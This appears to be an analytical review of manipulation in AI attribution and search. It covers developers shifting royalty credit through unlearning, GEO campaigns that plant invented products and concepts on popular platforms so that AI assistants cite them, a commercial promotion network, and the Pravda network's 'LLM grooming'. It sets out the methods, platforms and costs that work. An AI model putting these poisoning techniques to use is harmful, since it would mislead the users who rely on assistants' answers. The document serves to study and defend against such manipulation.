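*FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text, in a setup that gave contributors every advantage. An independent attributor holds authentic copies of the training data, examines the model that users actually get and chooses the scoring method. The developer doesn't know the method, never sees a score and can only decide how to train its model.

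The researchers trained a version of NanoGPT with about 11 million parameters on 20 popular books that are out of copyright. They treated 15 of the books as if their authors were owed money and the other five as free. The choice of free books varied across five rounds. The model continued passages from the books, and the attributor examined its output at 1,000 points. At each point it found the 1,000 most influential training examples and divided the payment equally among them. Any money for examples from the free books stayed with the developer.

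The developer could shift the credit in two ways. It could train the model further on the authors' books, which is an ordinary way to get more out of them. It could also make the model unlearn the free books by adjusting its parameters so that it predicted them worse. The table shows the results under TRAK and under LoGra, a version of influence functions designed for large language models. The accuracy column shows how often the model correctly predicted the next character in unseen passages from the authors' books. For the last column, the AI model GPT-4o picked which of the 20 books each continuation sounded like.

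| Model | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra | Accuracy on authors' text | Judge picked the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Further training | $0.65 (−9.1%) | $0.67 (−6.9%) | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Further training, mild unlearning | $0.47 (−35.8%) | $0.61 (−15.3%) | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Further training, stronger unlearning | $0.26 (−62.5%) | $0.60 (−16.7%) | 48.4% | 82.1% |

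This happens because gradient-based scores favour examples that the model fits badly, the same weakness that contributors exploit in the Outlier Attack. Further training shrinks the gradients of the authors' books by making the model fit them better, while unlearning increases the gradients of the free books by making it fit them worse. The attributor then credits the free books even when the model is imitating one of the authors' books.

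Some authors lost far more than the average. With stronger unlearning, the worst-hit author's payment fell by 88.6% under TRAK and 43.4% under LoGra. A developer could also single out a particular author. In a separate demonstration, Keating and colleagues trained a model on only the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, then targeted *Star Wars*. The model still produced text about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share of each dollar fell from 45 cents to 10.

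It is less clear that the developer kept the stylistic value it had stopped paying for. Keating and colleagues say the model retained or increased the value it got from the authors' books, but only the judge's guesses support this. Accuracy on the authors' own text fell in every version, from 68.1% to 48.4% in the one behind the headline figure of 62.5%. Keating and colleagues suspect that further training made the model overfit, meaning it learned the particular passages it saw instead of patterns that carry over to new ones. An overfitted model could easily score well with the judge by repeating characters' names and familiar phrases.

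A commercial developer would be unlikely to accept such a large loss of accuracy to save on royalties. Further training alone is the more plausible tactic, but it reduced the authors' share by only 7–9%. It also lowered accuracy, though a developer with more data and more careful training might avoid this. Keating and colleagues plan tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, which should clarify the trade-off.

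The size of the effect also depends on the scoring method. With stronger unlearning, the authors lost almost four times as much under TRAK as under LoGra. Sureel's method is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has this weakness. STIM requires a new licence for further training, which would make later adjustments more expensive, but a company could get a similar effect within the original training run by training on some works more often than others.

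A different contract could remove much of the developer's incentive to shift credit. In the experiment, each dollar was split between authors and free books, so the developer kept whatever the authors lost. If a contract instead set aside 72 cents for the authors and used the scores only to divide that sum among them, shifting credit to free books would save the developer nothing. The developer could still move money from one author to another, as in the *Star Wars* example, but would gain only if it had a stake in one of their catalogues. The disadvantage is that a developer that actually relied less on the authors' work would pay them just as much. STIM's public terms don't specify whether unlicensed music can absorb part of the credit for an output.

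### When the scorer has a favourite

A developer and a contributor can also work together. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, consider a company that trains a model, calculates influence scores and secretly wants to increase one seller's payment. The company searches for slightly different model parameters that place the seller's chosen example among the most influential and keep the model about as accurate as an honestly trained one. It does not change the data or the scoring formula.

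They explain that a cheat would go to this trouble because made-up scores could be detected. Honest influence scores for a simple model follow a formula, so a full table of them has a regular mathematical structure. An auditor who can submit test examples could check for that structure, which made-up scores would lack. Scores calculated correctly from a dishonest model would pass this check.

Yadav and colleagues tried the attack on three sets of photographs, using logistic regression on features from a ready-made image network. For each set, they picked 50 training images at random and tried to move each one to first place. They succeeded with 64%, 88% and 74% of the images while losing no more than three percentage points of accuracy. The highest success rate, 94%, came with a 5.4-point loss of accuracy. Just giving the chosen image more weight in training never moved it to first place,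 which is consistent with Keating and colleagues' finding that a model's best-learned material tends to score low.

Yadav and colleagues prove that the attack cannot change the influence of certain examples under any choice of parameters. Their models had at most about 206,000 parameters. The attack also requires detailed knowledge of the scoring method, which the developer in Keating and colleagues' paper managed without. Nobody has shown that the attack works on a music generator.

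It still matters for STIM that the developer doesn't do the scoring, because a developer that wanted to favour a particular catalogue would have to fool an outside scorer. Warner's purchase of Sureel raises a different concern. If several reasonable settings produce different royalties, a scorer with a stake in the result can pick the one it prefers without altering the model, as Diehl and Wilson showed for Data Shapley. There is no evidence that Sureel has favoured anyone. But STIM can approve other providers, and having two of them score the same outputs would help show how much the division of money depends on who measures it.

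### Flat fees, equal shares and logged choices

Other ways of paying musicians avoid some of these problems. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* contrasts Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse, which promise to trace influence inside a model, with LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide, which divide money by each contributor's share of the dataset. A developer can also pay a flat fee in advance, regardless of how the model later uses the music.

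A fourth option is to record which songs the system uses when it generates music. Morreale and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name attribution-by-design. They distinguish the songs that train a model from the songs that guide a particular output. A user might choose two licensed songs as a starting point, and the system would record the choice and pay the songs' owners. Payment would then depend on that record rather than on an estimate of influence.

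| Payment rule | How a contributor could game it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee in advance | Exaggerate the catalogue's value or cost | Conceal how useful the music is |
| Equal share per work | Register many cheap works | Underreport which works it used |
| Attribution score | Write pastiche, craft data or fake demand | Train the model to shift credit |
| Record of songs used | Have fake users choose their own songs | Steer users towards songs it owns |

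Giving each book an equal share would have resisted the training tricks in *FU-AUTHOR*. With 15 of the 20 books, the authors would receive 75 cents of every dollar however the developer trained its model. TRAK and LoGra gave them 72 cents before any manipulation, so even honest attribution hardly changed their combined share in this experiment. Attribution might matter more for dividing the money among individual authors, although the experiment has no independent measure of what each of them deserved.

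When every work earns an equal share, people can collect more by flooding the catalogue with works. Careful screening before admission can limit this. STIM consults rights holders individually, which works for a small catalogue but would be expensive for millions of songs. Paying by the minute instead of by work would remove the incentive to cut one song into ten, but it would reward people for making each song longer.

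A flat fee gives nobody a reason to manipulate an influence score after signing. But musicians don't share in the profits if their work proves valuable, and those signed to a label may not know what they will receive. Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* raises questions about such private deals, including when artists will be paid and how they could audit the payments.

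Records of users' choices are easier to audit than estimates of influence inside a model, and pastiche earns nothing unless people choose it. But royalties based on these choices don't pay for everything the model learned in training, so a developer could train on one catalogue and offer users another. A separate training fee, like STIM's, would cover that use. Automated accounts could still choose their owner's songs, as Smith's accounts played his tracks, so the royalty for each choice would have to stay below the cost of faking one.

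## Content written to be cited by AI assistants

A songwriter who wants to know whether a new song raised their attribution score has to wait for a company to train another model. Assistants that search the web retrieve pages when they answer, so a website owner can ask one a question, see within seconds whether it cites the site, then revise the page and ask again.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or placing web content so that AI assistants cite or repeat it. It can be worthwhile even if nobody pays for citations, because an assistant's recommendation can bring in customers, much as a high search ranking does.

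### Microsoft's citation counts and content marketplace

In February 2026 Microsoft released AI Performance, a report that gives site owners an official measure of their presence in AI answers. According to Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview*, the report covers the Copilot assistant, AI summaries in the Bing search engine and some partners' products. It shows how often these products display a site as a source and which pages they cite. It also lists a sample of "grounding queries", the phrases the AI used to search for material. Microsoft announced a separate scheme to pay for content the same month.

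Microsoft cautions that the citation counts do not show where a citation appeared or what role the page played in the answer. The announced measures also leave out clicks and the answers that cited a competitor instead. If a site's count doubles, its owner cannot tell whether assistants are citing the site more often for the same questions or people are asking more questions about its subject.

Microsoft recommends clear headings, tables, supporting evidence and regular updates to publishers who want more citations. A specialist publisher can use the grounding queries to find questions that its site answers badly, but a content farm can also use them to produce a cheap page for every phrase, as Demand Media did with search terms.

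Citation counts also miss brands that assistants mention without citing their sites. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which comes from a company that sells GEO services, analysed 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models to questions that named no brand. In a smaller test, four of 16 questions produced no citations in any of ten runs, but the answers could still name established brands. The model may have learned about them in training or from pages it did not list.

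Outsiders cannot assume that an assistant's citations include everything it read. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a plan to compare AI search tools from Perplexity and Google on the same questions. Perplexity's "search results" field was expected to show the pages its tool had retrieved, while Google's reference list would show only the pages its tool displayed. The researchers abandoned the plan after finding that Perplexity's field was identical to its citation list in every response they had.

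On Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, publishers set licensing terms, AI companies license the content for use in answers, and the marketplace reports how they used it. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) promises payment based on "delivered value". Microsoft designed the marketplace with publishers including The Associated Press, Condé Nast and Vox Media. Copilot was the first customer, and Yahoo was about to join.

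Microsoft had not settled how to measure the value of content. In Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar said a sports score might be worth little, while an AI company might pay far more for an irreplaceable source on an important decision. During the pilot, Microsoft negotiated prices with each publisher. It also built in feedback to show publishers how AI systems used their content, so they could learn what to do differently.

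Publishers could also use that feedback to learn how to inflate their payments. If the marketplace paid for each page used, a publisher could spread one article's facts over several pages, or have automated accounts ask questions that its articles answer, much as Michael Smith used automated accounts to play his songs. Paying only for improvements in the answer would discourage splitting, but two newspapers that reported the same fact might then both earn nothing, as under leave-one-out.

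### What rewriting a page can achieve

The term GEO comes from a 2024 study by Aggarwal and colleagues. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, Aggarwal's team gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries. They rewrote one of the five and measured its share of the answer, giving more weight to passages near the beginning.

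An unaltered source had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, and repeating keywords lowered it to 17.7%. The widely repeated claim that GEO increases visibility by up to 40% comes from the gain from quotations. That gain applies only to a page the model is already reading, and it comes at other sources' expense because the shares add up to 100%. When the researchers added references to a page, the fifth-ranked source gained 115% and the top-ranked one lost 30%.

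Martinez finds the strongest support for the claim that assistants favour pages that directly address the question and pages that appear early in the material supplied to the model. Support for including verifiable figures, definitions and comparisons is moderate. General recipes work poorly; in a test called C-SEO Bench, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement.

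A rewrite can even backfire, because a page has to pass through several stages before an assistant cites it:

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{search}) \times P(\text{cited}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Suppose the assistant always searches, and a rewrite raises a page's chance of being cited once retrieved from 20% to 25%. If the rewrite also lowers the page's chance of being retrieved from 50% to 35%, its overall chance of being cited falls from 10% to 8.75%. In SAGEO Arena, a test that included the retrieval stage, rewriting only the body of a page similarly reduced final citations by about 6%.

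Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands for *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* and published six versions of each brand's product online. One version was the original, and five GEO methods produced the others. All six had identical specifications and differed only in the wording of their descriptions and reviews and, in the main test, very slightly in price. The most successful method, CORE, repeatedly revises text according to how models rank it. Its version ranked first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

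This probably overstates what a seller could achieve. CORE had already used ChatGPT's rankings to improve its text, and the researchers gave the assistants the pages' addresses, so the pages did not have to compete for retrieval. The order of the links also had a large effect. When prices were equal, Gemini ranked CORE's version first for 82.5% of brands with the links in random order, but for only 24% and 29% with the links in two fixed orders. A Claude model that read the same text without web access usually ranked CORE's version last.

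Another of the five methods asks a language model to add compelling statistics and lets it invent them. An automatic checker flagged all 80 of the resulting descriptions for figures that the specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". It flagged only one of CORE's descriptions, so invented numbers were not the main reason for CORE's success. But the checker did not examine reviews or claims without numbers.

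### Planting an invented concept

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested the whole path from publication to answer. They first collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search tools to learn which sites each tool cited most. In April 2026 they posted 27 articles on three topics to nine popular platforms, including Medium and YouTube. Each article contained a "marker", a distinctive phrase or number that the researchers could recognise in an answer.

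| Topic | Tools that cited an article within seven days | Later answers citing an article | Later answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a technology debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages count answers from the day each tool first cited an article. The eight tools that cited the concept included all four in the study that mainly serve English-speaking users (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity).

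An invented concept is an easy case because an assistant has no genuine pages about it to consult, whereas the opinion had to compete with existing discussion. The product and the opinion had weaker results, but when Liu and colleagues tried ten more invented topics with only three posts each, nine reached at least one tool's answers. Almost a third of all 2,100 answers cited a post.

Platform choice mattered more than the number of posts. In all five matched comparisons, an article on a site that AI tools often cited appeared in answers before a similar article on a site they rarely cited. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog earned no citations within a week. Many of the often-cited sites are easy to join. Of 22 platforms tested, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

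The researchers deleted their articles after 11 days, and several tools were still citing them when the test ended four days later.

They also paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote a fictitious imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms. Within another hour, Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, had cited one of them and repeated its markers. The purchase shows that an attempt can cost very little, though one purchase does not establish a success rate.

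### The Apollo-9 wristband

The best-known demonstration aired on Chinese state television on 15 March 2026, when China Central Television's annual consumer rights programme featured the Apollo-9, a smart wristband that did not exist. Its supposed features included quantum-entanglement sensors and a blood glucose monitor that didn't pierce the skin.

The broadcaster had asked an industry insider to create the product using Liqing GEO, software sold openly in China. The software generated and distributed articles with reviews from fictional customers and praise from non-existent experts, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours of the release of more than a dozen articles. The China Media Project says one popular chatbot recommended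 it at first and several platforms did so three days later.

The programme did not name the models in these accounts. ByteDance said such systems did not affect Doubao, which is hard to reconcile with the $14 purchase. Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its model, Qwen. Even if that is true, users could still get bad recommendations, because a model can reason normally from pages that contain false information.

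The trade also exists outside China. 404 Media's *It is trivially easy to use Reddit to manipulate AI search* describes RedRover, a company that advertises brand placements on the discussion site Reddit as a way to change AI search results. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports that a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend a fake deodorant brand over real products. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a journalist's stunt that led ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to praise the journalist's hot-dog eating.

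### A network of 3,755 accounts

Whereas the broadcast showed a staged example, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, mapped a commercial operation already at work. In this trade, a client pays a vendor, whose accounts publish promotional articles on open platforms. Assistants then retrieve the articles when people ask what to buy. Outsiders cannot see which accounts work together, so the researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company and started from the accounts that published them. They searched for more accounts as follows:

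1. They collected an account's articles and had a language model pick out the names of likely clients.
2. They searched three Chinese platforms for the names that ordinary writers seldom mention.
3. They accepted an account if it promoted several clients, shared similar titles with another account for the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
4. They repeated the process with the newly accepted accounts.

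By October 2026 the researchers had found 3,755 accounts. They analysed 1,985 of these and classified 466,357 articles from those accounts as paid promotion. These numbers are inferences, since the researchers know for certain only that the two articles they ordered were paid for. In a check of 72 accounts, 60 of the 65 that the method accepted belonged to the network. But the sample contained only seven ordinary accounts, and the method wrongly accepted five of them.

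Unlike most of the search spam that earlier studies examined, the network mainly promotes ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food and face masks. Health products and financial services, where bad advice can do more harm, make up 17% and 14% of the articles for lesser-known clients. The accounts have almost no readers. On Bilibili, a Chinese video site that also hosts articles, the median network account has nine followers.

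As Chinese assistants began searching the web, recommendation lists and articles about which brand to choose rose from 16% of promotions on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. One campaign used 188 accounts to publish 1,185 articles naming a bicycle brand, many of which called it the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin, an assistant from the search company Baidu, repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the promoted brand's title to commercial promotion.

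Tang and colleagues then asked nine assistants the kinds of questions the articles target, such as which brand of liver pills is good. The strict figures in the table count only cited pages by known network accounts. The broad figures also include copies and any page that names the client, even if the coverage is genuine. The last two columns come from a separate set of 14 questions and compare the network's clients with leading brands in the same categories.

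| Assistant | Cited pages, strict | Cited pages, broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
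| DeepSeek | 0% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Wenxin's figures are probably high because it draws heavily on Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform that the network uses and that, like Wenxin, belongs to Baidu. The ChatGPT and Gemini results come from older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and may not apply to current versions.

The assistants named the clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%. The articles may not explain why lesser-known clients were named so often, since some have genuine coverage and the study did not compare them with similar brands that hadn't paid. Clients that bought more articles were not named more often. The assistants named a client in 59% of answers that cited at least one page naming it, and in 15% of other answers. The articles may have caused this gap, or better-known clients may appear more often in both sources and answers.

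### How vendors prove that they delivered

GEO vendors need to show clients a result. Beijing Youth Daily's investigation of the trade, *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), describes the usual procedure. The vendor and client choose which assistants and questions to target. The vendor asks the questions before starting, when the brand does not appear in the answers, and again after publishing the articles. If the brand now appears with the intended description, the vendor has met the basic terms of the deal. Clients may also check whether the mention is positive and whether it still appears when the question is reworded.

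A vendor's comparison of one answer before a campaign with one after is weak evidence that the campaign worked, because assistants often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a brand already appears in 30% of answers and the vendor does nothing. The brand still has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of being absent from the first answer and present in the second. If the vendor can ask five times afterwards and show the best answer, the chance of apparent success rises to 58%. A fair test would repeat the questions many times before and after the campaign, and track a similar brand that had not paid for one.

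The same problem affects claims about website traffic. In one case that Martinez reviews, a website optimized some of its pages, and its total visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold. But visits to the pages it hadn't optimized grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular, so the total growth overstates the effect of GEO.

Vendors still offer guarantees. One promised a top-three position on any AI platform, according to the China Media Project. Caixin Global reports that, for roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter, some vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask AI about a company's earnings will see the company's preferred version. Tang and colleagues found that heavy publishing did not reliably get clients into AI answers, which makes such promises doubtful.

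### Rules and defences in China

China's Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable as such, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to online promotion without an advertising label. But Cheng noted in March 2026 that China had no specific rules for GEO services. On 30 April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a campaign against misuse of AI. In its bulletin of 2 September, the regulator described malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning.

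Planted pages can change an AI assistant's answer without changing the underlying model, so calling the practice data poisoning blurs an important distinction. An expert quoted by Beijing Youth Daily compared planting such pages to giving the model a doctored reference room.

Public exposure changed the GEO trade more than it reduced it. In June Beijing Youth Daily found that the publicity had made more people aware of GEO. Vendors that once offered to influence a model's answers now sold services such as "source management". Tang and colleagues saw no drop in the number of active accounts after the broadcast. On the main Bilibili accounts, the share of promotions with titles that ranked products, a format the programme had featured, fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, and other formats replaced them.

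The bicycle campaign changed abruptly in early September, around the time of the regulator's bulletin, though the timing does not prove that the vendor was reacting to it. Many new articles warned that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then presented the brand's "real" standing. A filter for ranked lists would now miss most of the campaign.

Enforcement is difficult because an assistant's answer may change by the next day. The client can also blame the vendor, the vendor can call its work optimization, and the assistant's developer can attribute the answer to content on the open web.

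Some developers have added their own defences. DeepSeek sorts sources into tiers, according to an advertising association official quoted by Beijing Youth Daily. Government sites, central news media and registered company sites rank highest, while self-publishing accounts without news credentials count as high-risk. The tiers could explain DeepSeek's low figures in the table and why it cited none of the first three topics planted by Liu and colleagues, but neither study shows that they do. Ranking sources this way also disadvantages independent writers, gives state media more influence, and encourages vendors to buy space on established news sites, which some already do.

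*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes that the model mark each search result "keep" or "filter" before choosing its citations. The model uses only the text of the results and a library of past lessons, so it cannot detect that an account has nine followers or that dozens of accounts posted the same claim in the same week. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms look for coordinated accounts and that assistants treat articles from one network as a single source. Burnat and Davidson's clusters serve the same purpose for payments, and both approaches risk treating independent people as one.

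### Clear writing and deception

Honest publishers and manipulators both want assistants to cite them, so that aim alone does not distinguish them. Martinez suggests four tests. Are the facts and qualifications still true after the rewrite? Are the statistics, reviews and references real? Does the text inform the reader instead of giving the model hidden instructions? Does it disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly?

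A manufacturer that puts accurate specifications in a clear table on its own site passes all four tests. Invented heat-retention figures fail the second, even if the product is excellent. The Apollo-9 articles fail because both the product and its reviewers were fictional.

An accurate but unlabelled article about a real product is more contentious. A former prosecutor quoted by Beijing Youth Daily considers false information the only criterion for poisoning, which would exclude such an article. Tang and colleagues interpret the Chinese advertising rules as classing it as covert advertising even if every word is true.

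The four tests also apply to one article at a time, so they can miss a deception spread across many articles. If one vendor publishes the same recommendation through 188 accounts, each article may be accurate, but together they give a false impression of independent agreement. This is another case of false-name splitting, except that the vendor gains credibility instead of a larger payment.

### When every competitor optimizes

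Firms competing for the same recommendations cannot all gain from GEO. Suppose two firms share 100 recommendations worth $1 each, and optimizing costs a firm $10. If both or neither optimize, each gets 50. If only one does, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. The table shows what one firm earns after costs.

| | Rival does not optimize | Rival optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not optimize | $50 | $30 |
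| Firm optimizes | $60 | $40 |

Optimizing earns the firm $10 more whatever its rival does, but if both optimize, each earns $40 instead of the $50 it would earn if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Martinez describes how Hu models attacks on AI search as a repeated prisoner's dilemma to study when competitors would hold back. The China Media Project reports that a Chinese vendor made much the same point to state television, saying that businesses hope their rivals won't poison AI answers but do it themselves.

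Experiments partly support this. In C-SEO Bench, gains shrank as more competitors adopted the same methods. In the test by Kong and colleagues, the original product description competed with five optimized versions with the same specifications. The original's average rank out of 6 was 5.3 on ChatGPT, 5.8 on Grok and 4.9 on Gemini, so a seller who did nothing fell behind. Only one optimized version could come first, and buyers learned nothing useful from the ranking because the specifications didn't differ.

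There is much less evidence about the quality of answers. Competition could improve quality if sellers responded by publishing accurate specifications and answering questions they had ignored. Readers would then benefit even if no seller gained a larger share. Quality would suffer if inventing a test result remained cheaper than carrying out a test and assistants were as likely to cite invented results as real ones.

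Citations alone may not sustain original research, since readers who are satisfied with an assistant's answer don't need to click through to the source. Martinez cites a theoretical model in which citations and payment can keep creators investing in new material. Microsoft's marketplace could provide that payment, but only if it can distinguish original reporting from articles that copy it.

Planted articles can also affect AI models after the campaign that produced them ends. An expert interviewed by Beijing Youth Daily warns that later models may train on AI-written promotions, and that copies of one claim may then look like agreement among many sources. Deleting the original pages would not remove their influence from models already trained on them.

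## The Pravda network: propaganda sites that AI crawlers collect

The Pravda network, a collection of automated pro-Russian news sites, may be trying to get its text into the data that future models learn from. GEO vendors, by contrast, mostly want an assistant to retrieve a client's page now. The network's software copies items from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram, translates them, and reposts them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or politicians. The sites do no original reporting. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

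A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", meaning flooding the web with propaganda so that large language models would be trained on it and repeat its views. Other writers also apply the term to retrieval, where a developer can simply block the sites.

### Size and growth

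Viginum originally found five web domains. Researchers knew of 59 domains and subdomains by June 2024 and 182 by February 2025. The 182 addresses led to 97 distinct sites because many redirected to others.

The best-known estimate of the network's output, more than 3.6 million articles a year, comes from a small sample. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours, an average of 213 each, and scaled this up to 97 sites. One Serbian-language site published more than half of those articles, and without it the same method gives about 2 million a year. But the sample did not include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

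NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the most widely quoted study of the network in March 2025. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) described 3.6 million articles from 2024 as "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The figure came from the American Sunlight Project, which had estimated how many articles the sites published at the pace of early 2025, not how many reached an AI system.

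### Who the sites are for

Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, their homepages sometimes fail to scroll, and photographs overlap the text. The Russian state broadcaster RT has a polished site with an estimated 14.4 million visitors a month, so Russian propagandists know how to attract human readers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely intended audience was automated systems.

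The network's crawler instructions and its sitemap, a directory of its pages, also make the whole site easy for machines to copy, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). But ordinary publishers use the same files to help search engines find their pages, so this evidence doesn't show that the network targets AI developers in particular.

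The network's timing is even weaker evidence that it was built to influence chatbots. The American Sunlight Project dates its creation to February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, but NewsGuard dates its launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The two dates may refer to different parts of a larger operation, which Viginum calls Portal Kombat. If the earlier date is right, the operator probably built the network for another purpose, though it could have decided to target chatbots later.

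Some Russian propagandists want to influence AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a round table there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans by the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow contractor, for reference sites and fake think tanks that would influence both people and chatbots. *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that the plans for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. At least three sites resembling Wikipedia went online before their hosting company blocked them. The leaked documents show that another Russian operator wanted to influence AI, which makes the same motive plausible for Pravda but doesn't prove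 it.

The network could also persuade human readers, who are more likely to believe a claim they have seen several times, especially from apparently separate sources. A large network of copies makes this repetition more likely. It can also hide where a claim came from. A Wikipedia editor who would hesitate to cite RT, which is under sanctions, might cite a copy of the same article. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, most of them in Russian or Ukrainian. Such links reach human readers directly, and may reach models too, because developers train on Wikipedia.

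The operator may also need to impress whoever pays it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Millions of articles make an impressive total even if nobody reads them. Because software copies and translates the articles, the operator can pursue all these aims at once for little extra money.

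### The 33% figure

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

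This figure is high partly because two of the three prompt styles pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the neutral questions. It also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues criticise both choices and the lack of a full list of prompts.

The audit is stronger evidence that the chatbots are unreliable than that the network influenced them. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim. In the others, the chatbots may have drawn on the state media that Pravda copies, or accepted the question's premise.

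NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time. The comparable figure for March was 52%. Both figures include non-responses. The chatbots may have improved, or the May questions may have been easier.

### Data voids

In their own test on 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions. They asked each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Twenty-one of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four did both.

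They attribute the links to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. An assistant searching the web for such a topic finds few good pages, so a bad one has little competition. Three questions concerned widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. If the network had changed how the models generally describe the war, its influence should have appeared in answers to the broad questions too.

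The 416 answers amount to a much smaller sample, because the chatbots nearly always answered a repeated question the same way. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links to Pravda in response to four questions, and Grok produced the other six in response to one. Gemini never linked to Pravda but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so counting only links would have missed the chatbot that did so most often.

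Data voids and deliberate manipulation are also compatible. An invented event, like the invented concept that Liu and colleagues planted, creates its own void, because reputable journalists have no reason to cover it unless the story spreads widely enough to need debunking. Alyukov and colleagues reply that an operator trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But copying everything takes little effort, and it means the network already has a page wherever a void appears.

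Live web search has made these gaps more important. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, NewsGuard's wider audits of false news claims found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they gained access to the live web. Over the same period, the share of all questions that they answered falsely rose from 18% to 35%. Fewer refusals explain only part of this increase, because the share of false answers among the questions they did answer also rose, from about 26% to 35%.

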